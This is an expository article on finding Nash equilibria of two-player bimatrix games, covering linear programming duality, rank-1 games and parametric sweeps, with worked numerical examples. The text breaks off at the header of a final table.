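# Finding Nash equilibria with the tracing procedure and parametric linear programming

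## Two-player games, equilibria and linear programs

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player in a game, from which no player gains by deviating alone. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one, as long as the players may randomise. One family of methods computes an equilibrium by setting a single number to a value that makes the problem easy, solving the problem there, and following the solution as the number changes. In parametric linear programming, the number summarises one player's strategy. In the tracing procedure, devised by the economist John Harsanyi, changing the number shifts the players step by step from responding to prior beliefs about each other to responding to each other's actual strategies. For two players, linear algebra explains most of how this works, starting from the payoff tables.

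### Games and best responses

In a bimatrix game, player 1 picks a row of a table and player 2 picks a column, and neither knows the other's pick. A matrix A holds player 1's payoffs, and a matrix B of the same shape holds player 2's. *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (Adsul, Garg and colleagues, 2018) uses the following game as its main example. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

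| | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **row 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **row 2** | 0, −1 | 1, 0 |

In matrix form, with a semicolon between rows, A = [1 0; 0 1] and B = [1 −2; −1 0]. Both players do better when row and column match. A mismatch always lowers player 1's payoff by 1. It lowers player 2's payoff by 3 if player 1 has picked row 1, and by only 1 if player 1 has picked row 2.

A single row or column is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, written x for player 1 and y for player 2. Its support is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. The expected payoffs are x^T A y for player 1 and x^T B y for player 2, where ^T turns a column vector into a row vector. A best response to y is a mixed strategy x that maximizes player 1's expected payoff against y, and player 2's best responses to x are defined in the same way. A Nash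 equilibrium is a pair (x, y) of mutual best responses.

Taken literally, that definition compares x with infinitely many alternatives. The best-response condition replaces this with a finite check: x is a best response to y if and only if every row in the support of x earns the maximum against y. Von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, gives a short proof. The vector Ay lists what each row earns against y. Let u be its largest entry. Then

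x^T A y = u − Σᵢ xᵢ (u − (Ay)ᵢ).

No term in the sum is negative, so player 1 cannot earn more than u, and earns exactly u only if (Ay)ᵢ = u for every row with xᵢ > 0. Mixing therefore never earns more than the best pure strategy. A player who mixes in equilibrium is indifferent between the rows in the mixture, and the other player's indifference determines the probabilities.

This condition gives three equilibria in the example. At (row 1, column 1), switching rows would lower player 1's payoff from 1 to 0, and switching columns would lower player 2's from 1 to −2. At (row 2, column 2), switching would lower player 1's payoff from 1 to 0 and player 2's from 0 to −1. Both pairs are therefore equilibria. The third equilibrium is mixed, with x = (1/4, 3/4) and y = (1/2, 1/2). Against this y, each row earns 1/2. Against this x, column 1 earns 1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · (−1) = −1/2, and column 2 earns 1/4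 · (−2) + 3/4 · 0 = −1/2. Every pure strategy earns its player's maximum, so the condition holds. Player 2 is indifferent only if x₁ − x₂ = −2x₁, which together with x₁ + x₂ = 1 gives x₁ = 1/4.

The game has no other equilibria. In the two mismatched cells, player 1 would switch rows. A pair in which only one player mixes is not an equilibrium either. Each pure strategy has a single best response, so a player facing one has no reason to mix.

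That last argument works in any nondegenerate game, meaning a game in which no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than pure strategies in its support. In an equilibrium of such a game, the support of x is no larger than the set of best responses to y, which is no larger than the support of y. The same holds with the players swapped, so the two supports have equal size. Degenerate games can have infinitely many equilibria. If player 2's payoff at (row 1, column 2) in the example is changed from −2 to 1, player 2 is indifferent whenever player 1 plays row 1, and row 1 together with any y that puts at least half its weight on column 1 is an equilibrium.

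### The conditions as inequalities

The best-response condition still contains a maximum, which is awkward to compute with. Treating the two payoffs u and v as extra unknowns removes it. A pair (x, y) of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when some u and v satisfy

- (Ay)ᵢ ≤ u for every row i,
- (B^T x)ⱼ ≤ v for every column j,
- xᵢ = 0 or (Ay)ᵢ = u for every row i,
- yⱼ = 0 or (B^T x)ⱼ = v for every column j.

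The first line is linear in (y, u) and the second is linear in (x, v). Each line, together with the requirement that probabilities are nonnegative and add up to 1, describes a region with flat sides. The last two lines are the complementarity condition, which requires that for each pure strategy, either its probability is zero or its payoff inequality holds with equality. In the mixed equilibrium of the example, u = 1/2, v = −1/2 and all four payoff inequalities hold with equality.

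The inequalities are needed because equalising payoffs inside a guessed support does not rule out a better strategy outside it. In a game from von Stengel with three rows and two columns, player 1's payoff rows are (3, 3), (2, 5) and (0, 6). Against y = (1/2, 1/2), the first and third rows both earn 3, but the second earns 3.5.

In an equilibrium, each pure strategy is either a best response or played with probability zero. The difficulty is in finding out which condition holds for each strategy. Once that is known, the probabilities and payoffs follow from a system of linear equations. But a game with n rows and n columns has up to about 4^n pairs of supports to test, and searching the vertices of the two best-response polyhedra still means examining up to about 2.6^n vertices.

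### A linear program in two variables

A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints. The matrix A of the example supplies a small one. Let y₂ be the probability of column 2, so that column 1 has probability 1 − y₂. Row 1 then earns player 1 the amount 1 − y₂, and row 2 earns y₂. Suppose player 2 cares only about holding player 1's payoff down. The lowest ceiling u that player 2 can guarantee is the solution of

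minimise u subject to u ≥ 1 − y₂, u ≥ y₂, 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 1.

With y₂ on the horizontal axis and u on the vertical axis, the permitted points lie on or above a V whose tip is at (1/2, 1/2), between the vertical lines y₂ = 0 and y₂ = 1. This region has three corners, (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 1). If a linear program over a region with corners has an optimum, at least one corner is optimal, so it is enough to search the corners.

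Each corner here is the point where two constraints hold with equality, and such a pair of constraints is called a basis. At (0, 1) the basis consists of y₂ ≥ 0 and u ≥ 1 − y₂. If y₂ increases from 0 while u = 1 − y₂ still holds, the point moves down the left arm of the V until it reaches (1/2, 1/2), where u ≥ y₂ also holds with equality. The constraint u ≥ y₂ has then replaced y₂ ≥ 0 in the basis, and this exchange is called a pivot. Both edges from the new corner lead upwards, so u = 1/2 is optimal. Dantzig's simplex method, the standard procedure for linear programs, is a series of pivots.

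There is also a proof of optimality that needs no picture. Give the constraint u ≥ 1 − y₂ a weight x₁ and the constraint u ≥ y₂ a weight x₂, both nonnegative and adding up to 1. The weighted sum reads

u ≥ x₁(1 − y₂) + x₂y₂ ≥ min(x₁, x₂),

and it holds for every permitted point. With x₁ = x₂ = 1/2 it gives u ≥ 1/2, which the corner (1/2, 1/2) attains. Looking for the weights that give the highest lower bound is itself a linear program, the dual of the first. Any bound from the dual lies at or below any value from the original program (weak duality). The duality theorem says that the best bound and the best value coincide whenever both programs have permitted points at all.

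Because the two optimal values are equal, a constraint with positive weight must hold with equality at the optimum. Any slack in it would make the values differ. By the same reasoning, if player 2 uses a column, the weight on the matching row must attain the minimum. This property is called complementary slackness, and it has the same either-or form as the complementarity condition for equilibria.

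### Why a zero-sum game is a linear program

The weights x₁ and x₂ are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they form a mixed strategy of player 1. That is no accident of the example. In a zero-sum game, where B = −A, one player's gain is the other's loss, and player 2 does want to minimise player 1's payoff. For any matrix A, player 2 solves

minimise u subject to (Ay)ᵢ ≤ u for every row i, with y a mixed strategy,

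while player 1 looks for the highest payoff that is safe against every column:

maximise w subject to (x^T A)ⱼ ≥ w for every column j, with x a mixed strategy.

These two programs are duals of each other. *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 1999) explains that the equilibria of a zero-sum game are exactly the pairs of optimal solutions to these programs. Complementary slackness gives the either-or conditions for both players, and the common optimal value is the value of the game. The minimax theorem, that the most player 1 can guarantee equals the least to which player 2 can hold player 1, follows from the duality theorem.

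Von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. When George Dantzig described linear programming to him in October 1947, von Neumann replied with a lecture on duality, which he conjectured to be equivalent to the minimax theorem. In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, von Stengel (2022) argues that this equivalence, often repeated in textbooks, does not hold as usually presented, because Dantzig's 1951 derivation of duality from minimax needs an extra assumption about the solution of the game. He adds that this assumption is strong enough to prove duality more directly. Correct proofs that minimax implies duality do exist, and the converse, which matters for computing equilibria, was never in doubt.

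### The term that spoils the linear program

In a general game player 2 has payoffs of their own and no interest in holding player 1 down. Each player still faces a linear program when the other's strategy is fixed: given y, player 1 maximises x^T(Ay), which is linear in x. But y is unknown too. Any x, y, u and v that satisfy the linear inequalities above also satisfy x^T A y ≤ u and x^T B y ≤ v, and adding these gives

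x^T(A + B)y − u − v ≤ 0.

Equality holds exactly when both players are playing best responses. Finding an equilibrium therefore means maximising the left-hand side under linear constraints and reaching zero. Mangasarian and Stone published this formulation in 1964. If u and v are as low as the constraints allow, the distance below zero is the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response.

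In a zero-sum game A + B = 0, the first term vanishes and a linear program remains. Otherwise x^T(A + B)y multiplies one player's unknown probabilities by the other's. With x₂ as the probability of row 2, the term in the main example is

(2 − 3x₂)(1 − 2y₂) = 2 − 3x₂ − 4y₂ + 6x₂y₂,

and the product x₂y₂ is not linear.

The equilibria of the example game cannot be the solution set of any linear program in x and y, because the optimal solutions of a linear program form a convex set. If both pure equilibria were optimal, their midpoint x = y = (1/2, 1/2) would be optimal too. The midpoint is not an equilibrium, since against this x column 1 gives player 2 an average payoff of 0 and column 2 gives −1, so player 2 does better by playing only column 1. In the program with the product term, the lowest permitted payoffs at the midpoint are u = 1/2 and v = 0 and the product term is 0, so the objective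 is −1/2.

### Rank, and the first step beyond zero-sum

How hard the product term is to handle depends on A + B. In *Games of Fixed Rank*, Kannan and Theobald proposed classifying bimatrix games by the rank of A + B, the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it. Zero-sum games have rank 0. In a rank-1 game, A + B = ab^T for two vectors a and b, so the two players' payoffs in row i and column j add up to aᵢbⱼ. In the main example, A + B = [2 −2; −1 1], which is ab^T with a = (2, −1) and b = (1, −1).

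Rank-1 games are the smallest extension of zero-sum games in this ordering. Theobald (2007) notes in *Enumerating the Nash Equilibria of Rank 1-Games* that a nondegenerate zero-sum game has exactly one equilibrium, while nondegenerate rank-1 games can have arbitrarily many.

The rank of A + B can change, however, without any change in the equilibria. Adding a constant to one column of A changes no comparison between rows, and adding a constant to one row of B changes no comparison between columns, but either can change the rank. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (Heyman and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of constant-sum games. If the payoffs in every cell add up to 5, the rank is 1, yet the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. Kannan and Theobald note that a game is equivalent to a zero-sum game whenever aᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ, the sum of the two payoffs in a cell, is a number that depends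 only on the row plus a number that depends only on the column. If the sum is instead the product of two such numbers, the game has rank 1 and is generally not equivalent to a zero-sum game.

The main example is not equivalent to a zero-sum game, since it is nondegenerate and has three equilibria. It is also too small to show the effect of restricting the rank to 1, because the restriction matters only in larger games. By a lemma of Theobald's, any square game of full rank has the same equilibria as some game of rank one lower, so every game with two rows and two columns can be rewritten with rank at most 1.

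What rank 1 buys is a product of a simple kind. The troublesome term becomes

x^T(A + B)y = (x^T a)(b^T y),

one number that depends only on player 1's strategy times one number that depends only on player 2's. Maximising a function with such a product in it under linear constraints is still NP-hard in general, as Adsul and colleagues point out, so the factoring alone does not make the problem easy. But each factor is a single number with a known range. Hold b^T y at a fixed value ξ, and the objective turns into (x^T a)ξ − u − v, which is linear in everything that remains unknown. For that one value of ξ the problem is a linear program again, and any strategy pair that brings its optimum to zero is an equilibrium of the original game.

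## Listing all equilibria by sweeping a parameter

For a rank-1 game, Theobald solves this linear program for every possible value of ξ in a single pass, from the smallest to the largest. Each solution with an optimal value of zero is an equilibrium, and in a nondegenerate game the pass finds all of them.

### What the objective measures

Mangasarian and Stone proved in *Two-person nonzero-sum games and quadratic programming* (1964) that, under the payoff inequalities, x^T(A + B)y − u − v is never positive and equals zero exactly at the equilibria. When u and v are as low as the inequalities allow, the amount by which this expression falls below zero is the total that the two players lose by not playing best responses. We call this total the regret of the pair (x, y).

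The best value is known in advance to be zero, so any pair that reaches it is optimal without further proof. But we still need a way to find such a pair. A product of two linear functions can have local maxima that are not global, so a method that only moves to better neighbouring points may get stuck at one of them.

### Fixing ξ

With A + B = ab^T the objective is (x^T a)(b^T y) − u − v. Theobald adds the equation b^T y = ξ, treats ξ as a given number, and gets the linear program LP(ξ):

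maximise ξ(x^T a) − u − v
subject to (Ay)ᵢ ≤ u for every row i, (B^T x)ⱼ ≤ v for every column j, b^T y = ξ, with x and y mixed strategies.

The feasible region is unbounded because u and v can be arbitrarily large, but the program still has an optimum because the objective cannot exceed zero. The optimal value is minus the smallest regret among all strategy pairs with b^T y = ξ.

The parameter ξ only needs to range from min bⱼ to max bⱼ, because b^T y = Σⱼ bⱼyⱼ is an average of the entries of b weighted by player 2's probabilities. Every strategy pair in the game therefore belongs to exactly one LP(ξ) with ξ in this interval, and every value in the interval occurs for some y.

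In a zero-sum game, a and b are zero vectors and the interval contains only ξ = 0. Theobald shows that the dual of LP(0) then has the same constraints as LP(0), so one linear program contains both players' problems.

The interval also shrinks to a point when all entries of b are equal. All columns of A + B are then identical, and the game is called row-constant. For example, let A = [2 7; 1 8] and B = [2 −3; 7 0]. The payoffs sum to 4 in each cell of row 1 and 8 in each cell of row 2, so a = (4, 8), b = (1, 1), and ξ = 1 whatever player 2 does. Subtracting 4 from row 1 of B and 8 from row 2 changes no comparison between columns and leaves −A, so the game has the equilibria of a zero-sum game. If the entries of a are equal instead, the interval keeps its length, but x^T a is constant. The objective is then linear even without fixing ξ, and one linear program is again enough.

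### Two halves, and older work on programs with a parameter

No constraint of LP(ξ) contains unknowns of both players. The column inequalities involve only x and v, while the row inequalities and the equation b^T y = ξ involve only y and u. The program therefore falls into two separate halves, and its optimal value is F(ξ) − G(ξ), where

F(ξ) is the largest value of ξ(x^T a) − v over player 1's strategies, and G(ξ) is the smallest value of u over player 2's strategies with b^T y = ξ.

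The parameter ξ appears in the objective of player 1's half and on the right-hand side of a constraint in player 2's half. *Approximation Algorithms for Right-Hand-Side Parametric Linear Programming Problems* (Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues, 2026) shows how these cases differ. When the parameter is in the objective, the value of a fixed solution is linear in the parameter, and the same solution can stay optimal over a whole interval. When the parameter is on the right-hand side, the solution generally has to change whenever the parameter does, and only the basis stays the same over an interval. During the sweep, x therefore stays at one corner for a while and then jumps to another, whereas y moves continuously.

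F and G are both convex and piecewise linear, but their difference need not be convex or concave, and it can rise and fall many times. Regret is never negative, so F never exceeds G, and the equilibria lie where the two curves touch.

Player 1's half is a problem studied in the 1950s. *Parametric Objective Function (Part 1)* (Saaty and Gass, 1954) solves a linear program with costs cⱼ + θcⱼ′ for every value of the number θ. Barring degeneracy, each optimal solution belongs to one interval of θ, and the procedure moves from that interval to a neighbouring one that shares a single point with it. *The computational algorithm for the parametric objective function* (Gass and Saaty, 1955) describes the task as finding all solutions of a program with two objectives as their relative weight varies. F(ξ) is such a program. Its objectives are to make x^T a large and v small, and ξ is the weight on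 the first. *Parametric Objective Function (Part 2)* (Gass and Saaty, 1955) outlines the extension to several parameters.

An ancestor of this idea is a method for certain planning problems that Leonid Kantorovich published in 1939, before Dantzig's simplex method existed. According to van de Panne and Rahnama's *The First Algorithm for Linear Programming*, Kantorovich's method is equivalent to a parametric method and to the simplex method with a special rule for choosing the variable that enters the basis. *Parametric Programming and the Primal-Dual Algorithm* (1959) contains a related equivalence between the Gass–Saaty algorithm and the primal-dual procedures of Dantzig, Ford and Fulkerson.

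To handle products, Theobald drew on Konno and Kuno, whose 1992 work on linear multiplicative programs used a parametric simplex method to minimise a product of two linear functions. The objective for a rank-1 game adds the linear term −u − v to the product. Konno and Kuno also sought only one optimal solution, whereas the optimal value for a game is known to be zero and the task is to list every point that attains it.

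### The loop and its two kinds of basis change

P is the region of permitted (x, v), and Q is the region of permitted (y, u). If the game has m rows and n columns, a corner of P is a point where m of its inequalities hold with equality, and a corner of Q is a point where n of its inequalities do. In LP(ξ), the equation b^T y = ξ replaces one of the n inequalities from Q, so a basis consists of m inequalities from P and n − 1 from Q. The algorithm runs as follows.

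1. Set ξ to the smallest entry of b and solve LP(ξ).
2. If the optimal value is 0, report x and y as an equilibrium.
3. Compute the range of ξ on which the current basis still gives an optimal solution, and move ξ to the right end of that range.
4. Exchange one constraint in the basis and return to step 2, until ξ reaches the largest entry of b.

The third step takes little computation because, for a fixed basis, both the solution and the dual weights that certify its optimality are linear functions of ξ. The solution must satisfy the constraints outside the basis, which restricts ξ to an interval [α₁, α₂], and the weights must be nonnegative, which restricts ξ to an interval [β₁, β₂]. The basis is optimal where these intervals overlap, and the right end of the overlap is the smaller of α₂ and β₂.

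If α₂ is smaller, feasibility fails in player 2's half. As ξ grows, y and u move along an edge of Q until an inequality that was slack becomes an equality. Either a row that used to earn less than u now earns u, and so becomes a best response to y, or a column that player 2 was playing has reached probability zero. For the sweep to continue, one of the old equalities must become slack, so that a row stops being a best response or an unplayed column enters play. Theobald makes this exchange with a step of the dual simplex method.

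Theobald also lists a version of this change for player 1, where x meets a new constraint. This never happens in a nondegenerate game. The constraints on x and v do not involve ξ, so x does not change between pivots.

If β₂ is smaller, x stops being optimal, so the change is in player 1's half. The old x is still feasible, but a dual weight has reached zero, and for any larger ξ another corner of P does better. An ordinary simplex step moves x along an edge of P to that corner while ξ, y and u stay fixed. A row may enter or leave the support of x, and a column may become or stop being a best response to x. Each such step raises x^T a because ξ is the weight on x^T a.

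### A sweep by hand

Theobald's example is the game A = [2 7; 1 8], B = [2 1; 7 8]. The payoff matrices add up to [4 8; 8 16], which is ab^T with a = b = (2, 4). In row i and column j, player 1 earns 2j² − (i − j)² and player 2 earns 2i² − (i − j)². The first term depends only on what the other player does, so each player wants to pick the same number as the other. Both can play 1, both can play 2, or both can mix half and half. The sweep should find these three equilibria without using these payoff formulas.

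We start with player 2's half. If y₂ is the probability of column 2, then ξ = 2(1 − y₂) + 4y₂ = 2 + 2y₂, so the sweep runs from ξ = 2 to ξ = 4, and y₂ = ξ/2 − 1. The payoff is 2 + 5y₂ = 5ξ/2 − 3 for row 1 and 1 + 7y₂ = 7ξ/2 − 6 for row 2. G(ξ) is the larger of these payoffs, which are equal at ξ = 3.

In player 1's half, let x₂ be the probability of row 2, so that x^T a = 2 + 2x₂. Player 2 gets 2 + 5x₂ from column 1 and 1 + 7x₂ from column 2, which are equal at x₂ = 1/2. P has three corners, at x₂ = 0 with v = 2, at x₂ = 1/2 with v = 9/2, and at x₂ = 1 with v = 8. At these corners, ξ(x^T a) − v equals 2ξ − 2, 3ξ − 9/2 and 4ξ − 8, and F(ξ) is the largest of the three.

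At **ξ = 2**, player 2 plays column 1 and u = 2. The three corners of P have values 2, 3/2 and 0, so the optimum has x = (1, 0) and v = 2. The value of LP(2) is 2 · 2 − 2 − 2 = 0, and the first equilibrium is (row 1, column 1), with a payoff of 2 for each player.

For ξ slightly above 2, the basis consists of x₂ ≥ 0, the inequality for column 1 and the inequality for row 1. The solution is feasible as long as y₂ ≥ 0 and the payoff of row 2 is at most that of row 1, which holds for ξ from 2 to 3. Raising x₂ from 0 adds 2ξ to ξ(x^T a) and 5 to v per unit, so it does not improve the objective as long as 2ξ ≤ 5. The basis therefore stops being optimal at ξ = 5/2, before it becomes infeasible at ξ = 3. Up to ξ = 5/2, the value of LP(ξ) is (2ξ − 2) − (5ξ/2 − 3) = 1 − ξ/2.

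At ξ = 5/2, y = (3/4, 1/4), u = 13/4 and the value is −1/4. The constraint x₂ ≥ 0 leaves the basis and the inequality for column 2 enters, so x jumps from (1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2). Row 2 now has positive probability, and column 2 becomes a best response to x.

At this ξ, both corners and all their mixtures give the same value, since 5 − 2 − 13/4 = 15/2 − 9/2 − 13/4 = −1/4. The corners differ in which player has the regret. With x = (1, 0), player 1 loses nothing, and player 2 loses 1 whenever column 2 comes up, which happens a quarter of the time. With x = (1/2, 1/2), player 2 is indifferent, and player 1 loses 1/2 whenever row 2 comes up, which happens half the time. The pivot happens at ξ = 5/2 because total regret is smaller below that point if player 2 has it, and smaller just above it if player 1 does.

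On the next stretch, the basis contains the inequalities for both columns and for row 1. Optimality now depends on two dual weights, w₁ on column 1 and w₂ on column 2, which add up to 1 and satisfy 5w₁ + 7w₂ = 2ξ. So w₁ = 7/2 − ξ and w₂ = ξ − 5/2, and both stay nonnegative until ξ passes 7/2. Feasibility still ends at ξ = 3, so this time the basis becomes infeasible before it stops being optimal. The value is (3ξ − 9/2) − (5ξ/2 − 3) = ξ/2 − 3/2, which rises to zero at ξ = 3.

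At **ξ = 3**, y = (1/2, 1/2), and rows 1 and 2 both give player 1 a payoff of 9/2. The value is 3 · 3 − 9/2 − 9/2 = 0, so the half-and-half mixture is the second equilibrium. Just before this point, player 1 was playing row 2 although row 1 gave a higher payoff. The inequality for row 2 enters the basis and the inequality for row 1 leaves it, because row 1 is not a best response to y from here on. The strategy x does not change.

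**At ξ = 7/2**, the value has fallen again, to −1/4, following the formula (3ξ − 9/2) − (7ξ/2 − 6) = 3/2 − ξ/2. Player 2 plays y = (1/4, 3/4), and u = 25/4. The weight w₁ is now zero, so the inequality for column 1 leaves the basis and x₁ ≥ 0 enters. As a result, x jumps to (0, 1) and v rises from 9/2 to 8.

On the last interval, the value is (4ξ − 8) − (7ξ/2 − 6) = ξ/2 − 2, which reaches zero at ξ = 4. Here y = (0, 1) and u = 8, so the third equilibrium is (row 2, column 2), with a payoff of 8 for each player. The sweep ends here because 4 is the largest entry of b.

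The four bases and their ranges are:

| Stretch of ξ | x | Feasible for ξ in | Optimal for ξ in | Value of LP(ξ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5/2 | (1, 0) | [2, 3] | up to 5/2 | 1 − ξ/2 |
| 5/2 to 3 | (1/2, 1/2) | [2, 3] | [5/2, 7/2] | ξ/2 − 3/2 |
| 3 to 7/2 | (1/2, 1/2) | [3, 4] | [5/2, 7/2] | 3/2 − ξ/2 |
| 7/2 to 4 | (0, 1) | [3, 4] | from 7/2 | ξ/2 − 2 |

The example is the smallest member of a family from Kannan and Theobald. With d rows and d columns and the same payoff formulas, a = b = (2, 4, …, 2d), and the game has at least 2d − 1 equilibria. The sweep repeats the pattern above, with value 0 at every whole number from 2 to 2d and −1/4 halfway between. When d ≥ 3, a new kind of step occurs at ξ = 4. Player 2 has shifted all probability to column 2, and for the sweep to continue, column 3 must enter while column 1 stays out of play. This feasibility change exchanges one column for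 another without involving a row.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theobald proves that the algorithm lists all Nash equilibria of a nondegenerate rank-1 game. Each equilibrium (x, y) has a value ξ = b^T y in the interval, and it is an optimal solution of LP(ξ) because its objective value is zero. If another equilibrium had the same ξ, every point between the two would also be an optimal solution with value zero. The game would then have infinitely many equilibria, which a nondegenerate game cannot have. So the sweep finds only this equilibrium when it solves LP(ξ) at that value.

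The loop tests only finitely many values of ξ, but in a nondegenerate game it misses no equilibria. At an equilibrium, y and u form a corner of Q, where n inequalities hold with equality. Between pivots, only n − 1 of them do. An equilibrium can therefore occur only at a feasibility change or at an end of the interval, and the loop tests all those points. In the worked game, the equilibria are at ξ = 2, 3 and 4, and the two optimality changes at 5/2 and 7/2 are not equilibria.

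The same theorem shows that the running time is polynomial in the number of corners of P times the number of corners of Q. The proof counts possible bases, each of which pairs a corner of P with n − 1 inequalities that belong to a corner of Q. Theobald left open how much a better analysis could improve this bound. Considering the two halves separately gives a smaller bound on the number of basis changes, at least if P and Q are in general position, as Theobald assumes. Each corner of P is optimal on at most one interval of ξ, and the solution passes each corner of Q at most once because ξ only increases. The number of basis changes is therefore at most the number of corners of P plus the number of corners of Q. In the worked game, P and Q have three corners each, so the product is 9 and the sum is 6, and the sweep made 3 changes.

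Neither count is polynomial in the size of the game, since the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of strategies. No algorithm that lists every equilibrium can avoid this in the worst case, because von Stengel's *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* (2012) constructs games with 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria. Sweeps can also be long outside game theory. Nemesch and colleagues point out that in parametric versions of the shortest path, minimum cut and assignment problems, the number of breakpoints can grow faster than any polynomial in the input size, although each problem is easy for a single parameter value.

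Degenerate games cause two problems. First, more inequalities than necessary can hold with equality at a corner, and a poorly chosen pivoting rule may then cycle through the same bases forever. The standard remedies from linear programming also work here, such as perturbing the data symbolically or breaking ties in a fixed lexicographic order. INFORMS's *Brief Biography* credits Gass with showing that parametric programming itself can get the simplex method past degeneracy. Second, there may be infinitely many equilibria. Theobald's modified algorithm finds the extreme equilibria, the finitely many corner points from which one can reconstruct the whole set.

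LP(ξ) has both x and y as unknowns, and its two sets of constraints are largely unrelated. Adsul and colleagues instead fix λ = x^T a. Their linear program uses only A and b. Its solution is x, and the solution of its dual is y.

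## Breakpoints and the branches between them

For each λ, the linear program of Adsul and colleagues gives the equilibria of a simpler, zero-sum game. The vector a is used only afterwards, to check which of these are also equilibria of the original game.

### From a rank-1 game to a zero-sum game

In a rank-1 game, B = −A + ab^T. Against a mixed strategy x, column j therefore pays player 2

−(x^T A)ⱼ + (x^T a)bⱼ.

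The vector a affects player 2's payoffs only through the number x^T a. If we replace this number by a fixed λ, player 2's payoff from column j is −(x^T A)ⱼ + λbⱼ, the same as in the game (A, −A + 1λb^T), where 1 is a column of ones. In this game player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains and receives a bonus of λbⱼ for choosing column j. In the original game the bonus is aᵢbⱼ, which also depends on player 1's row i.

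A pair (x, y) with x^T a = λ is an equilibrium of (A, B) exactly when it is an equilibrium of (A, −A + 1λb^T). Each column's payoff to player 2 against x is the same in both games, so y is a best response to x either in both or in neither. Player 1 has the matrix A in both games, so x is a best response to y either in both or in neither.

The new game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, because subtracting λbⱼ from column j of A leaves the equilibria unchanged and turns player 1's matrix into A − 1λb^T, the negative of player 2's.

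We can think of λ as a guess at x^T a. The zero-sum game for that guess has an equilibrium (x, y), and if x^T a equals λ, then (x, y) is also an equilibrium of the original game. Only guesses between the smallest and largest entries of a can be right, as with ξ and the entries of b.

### The two programs and their value

In the zero-sum game, player 2 minimises an upper bound w on player 1's payoff, subject to (Ay)ᵢ − λ(b^T y) ≤ w for every row i. Here λ multiplies unknowns in the constraints, which usually makes a linear program hard to follow as λ changes. *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (Istace, Derval and colleagues, 2026) explains that, while the basis stays fixed, the optimal value of such a program is a ratio of two polynomials in λ. *On the Complexity of Linear Programs with Parametric Constraint Matrices* (Boveroux, Carvalho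 and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two variables and three constraints whose optimal value has local minima near λ = −0.35 and λ = 0.4 and a local maximum at λ = 0. It also proves that finding the smallest or largest optimal value over an interval of λ is NP-hard in general.

The game avoids this difficulty because λ enters every row constraint through the same term, λ(b^T y). Setting u = w + λ(b^T y) moves it into the objective, and player 2's program becomes

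maximise λ(b^T y) − u subject to (Ay)ᵢ ≤ u for every row i, with y a mixed strategy.

Its permitted region is Q, the same region as in the sweep over ξ, and Q does not depend on λ. The dual is player 1's program:

minimise v subject to λbⱼ − (x^T A)ⱼ ≤ v for every column j, with x a mixed strategy.

Once the terms with x and v are moved to the left, λ appears only on the right-hand side. At the optimum, u is player 1's payoff and v is player 2's payoff in the game (A, −A + 1λb^T). As in zero-sum games, the equilibria are the pairs of optimal solutions.

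We call the common optimal value of the two programs φ(λ). For every λ, some corner of Q is optimal for player 2's program. At each corner (y, u), the objective λ(b^T y) − u is a straight line in λ. Since Q has finitely many corners, φ is the maximum of finitely many straight lines, so it is piecewise linear and convex.

In the main example, b = (1, −1) and b^T y = 1 − 2y₂. The corners of Q, written as (y₂, u), are (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 1), the same as those of the V-shaped region from the first section. They give the lines λ − 1, −1/2 and −λ − 1. The highest line is −λ − 1 up to λ = −1/2, then −1/2 up to λ = 1/2, then λ − 1, so the breakpoints are −1/2 and 1/2.

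The slope of φ is b^T y, the quantity called ξ in the other sweep. At a breakpoint, at least two corners are optimal, and the left and right slopes of φ are the smallest and largest values of b^T y among all optimal y. Since φ is convex, b^T y never falls as λ rises.

### What moves and what stays

Nemesch and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a one-variable program, which minimises x subject to x ≥ λ and x ≥ 0, for λ between 1 and 2. The solution, x = λ, changes with λ. The dual program, which maximises λy subject to 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, has the solution y = 1 throughout. If we extend the range of λ below zero, there is a breakpoint at λ = 0. For negative λ, the solutions are x = 0 and y = 0. At λ = 0, x is still 0, but every y from 0 to 1 is optimal.

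The equilibria of the games (A, −A + 1λb^T) follow the same pattern. If the game is nondegenerate and the programs are in general position, these equilibria form a path of line segments.

Between two breakpoints, y stays at one corner of Q while x moves along a line as λ grows. The corner is fixed because y has to make player 1 indifferent between the rows in use, and player 1's payoffs do not depend on λ. Player 2's payoffs from the columns in use do depend on λ, so x has to change to keep player 2 indifferent between them.

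At a breakpoint, λ and x stay fixed while y moves along an edge of Q to the next corner. x stops, causing a breakpoint, when either an unused column becomes as good for player 2 as the columns in use or a row's probability falls to zero. In the first case the column then enters y, and in the second the row's payoff starts to fall below u. The move along the edge ends when an unused row becomes a best response and then enters x, or when a column's probability falls to zero and its payoff then drops below v. The next constraint to loosen is always the complement of the one that just became tight, so this is complementary pivoting. Adsul and colleagues point out that a variant of Carlton Lemke's 1965 algorithm can trace the path.

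As λ changes, the optimal y jumps at breakpoints, while x varies continuously. Istace and colleagues study such jumps for linear programs in general. When the parameter is in the objective, a chosen optimal solution can be discontinuous, but a continuous choice exists if solutions only need to be within ε of optimal, for any ε > 0, however small. In the main example, column 2 stops being optimal for player 2's program just above λ = −1/2, but at λ = −1/2 + δ it misses the optimum by only δ. The path has no gap at a breakpoint because it includes the whole edge between the two corners.

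### The main example

In the main example, a = (2, −1), so λ runs from −1 to 2. Player 2's payoffs in the modified game are [λ − 1, −λ; λ, −λ − 1]. When player 2 mixes, both columns must pay the same, so λ − x₁ = −λ − x₂. With x₁ = 1 − x₂, this gives x₂ = 1/2 − λ, which is a probability only for λ between −1/2 and 1/2. The whole path is:

| λ | x | y | φ(λ) | x^T a | λ at which x^T a = λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
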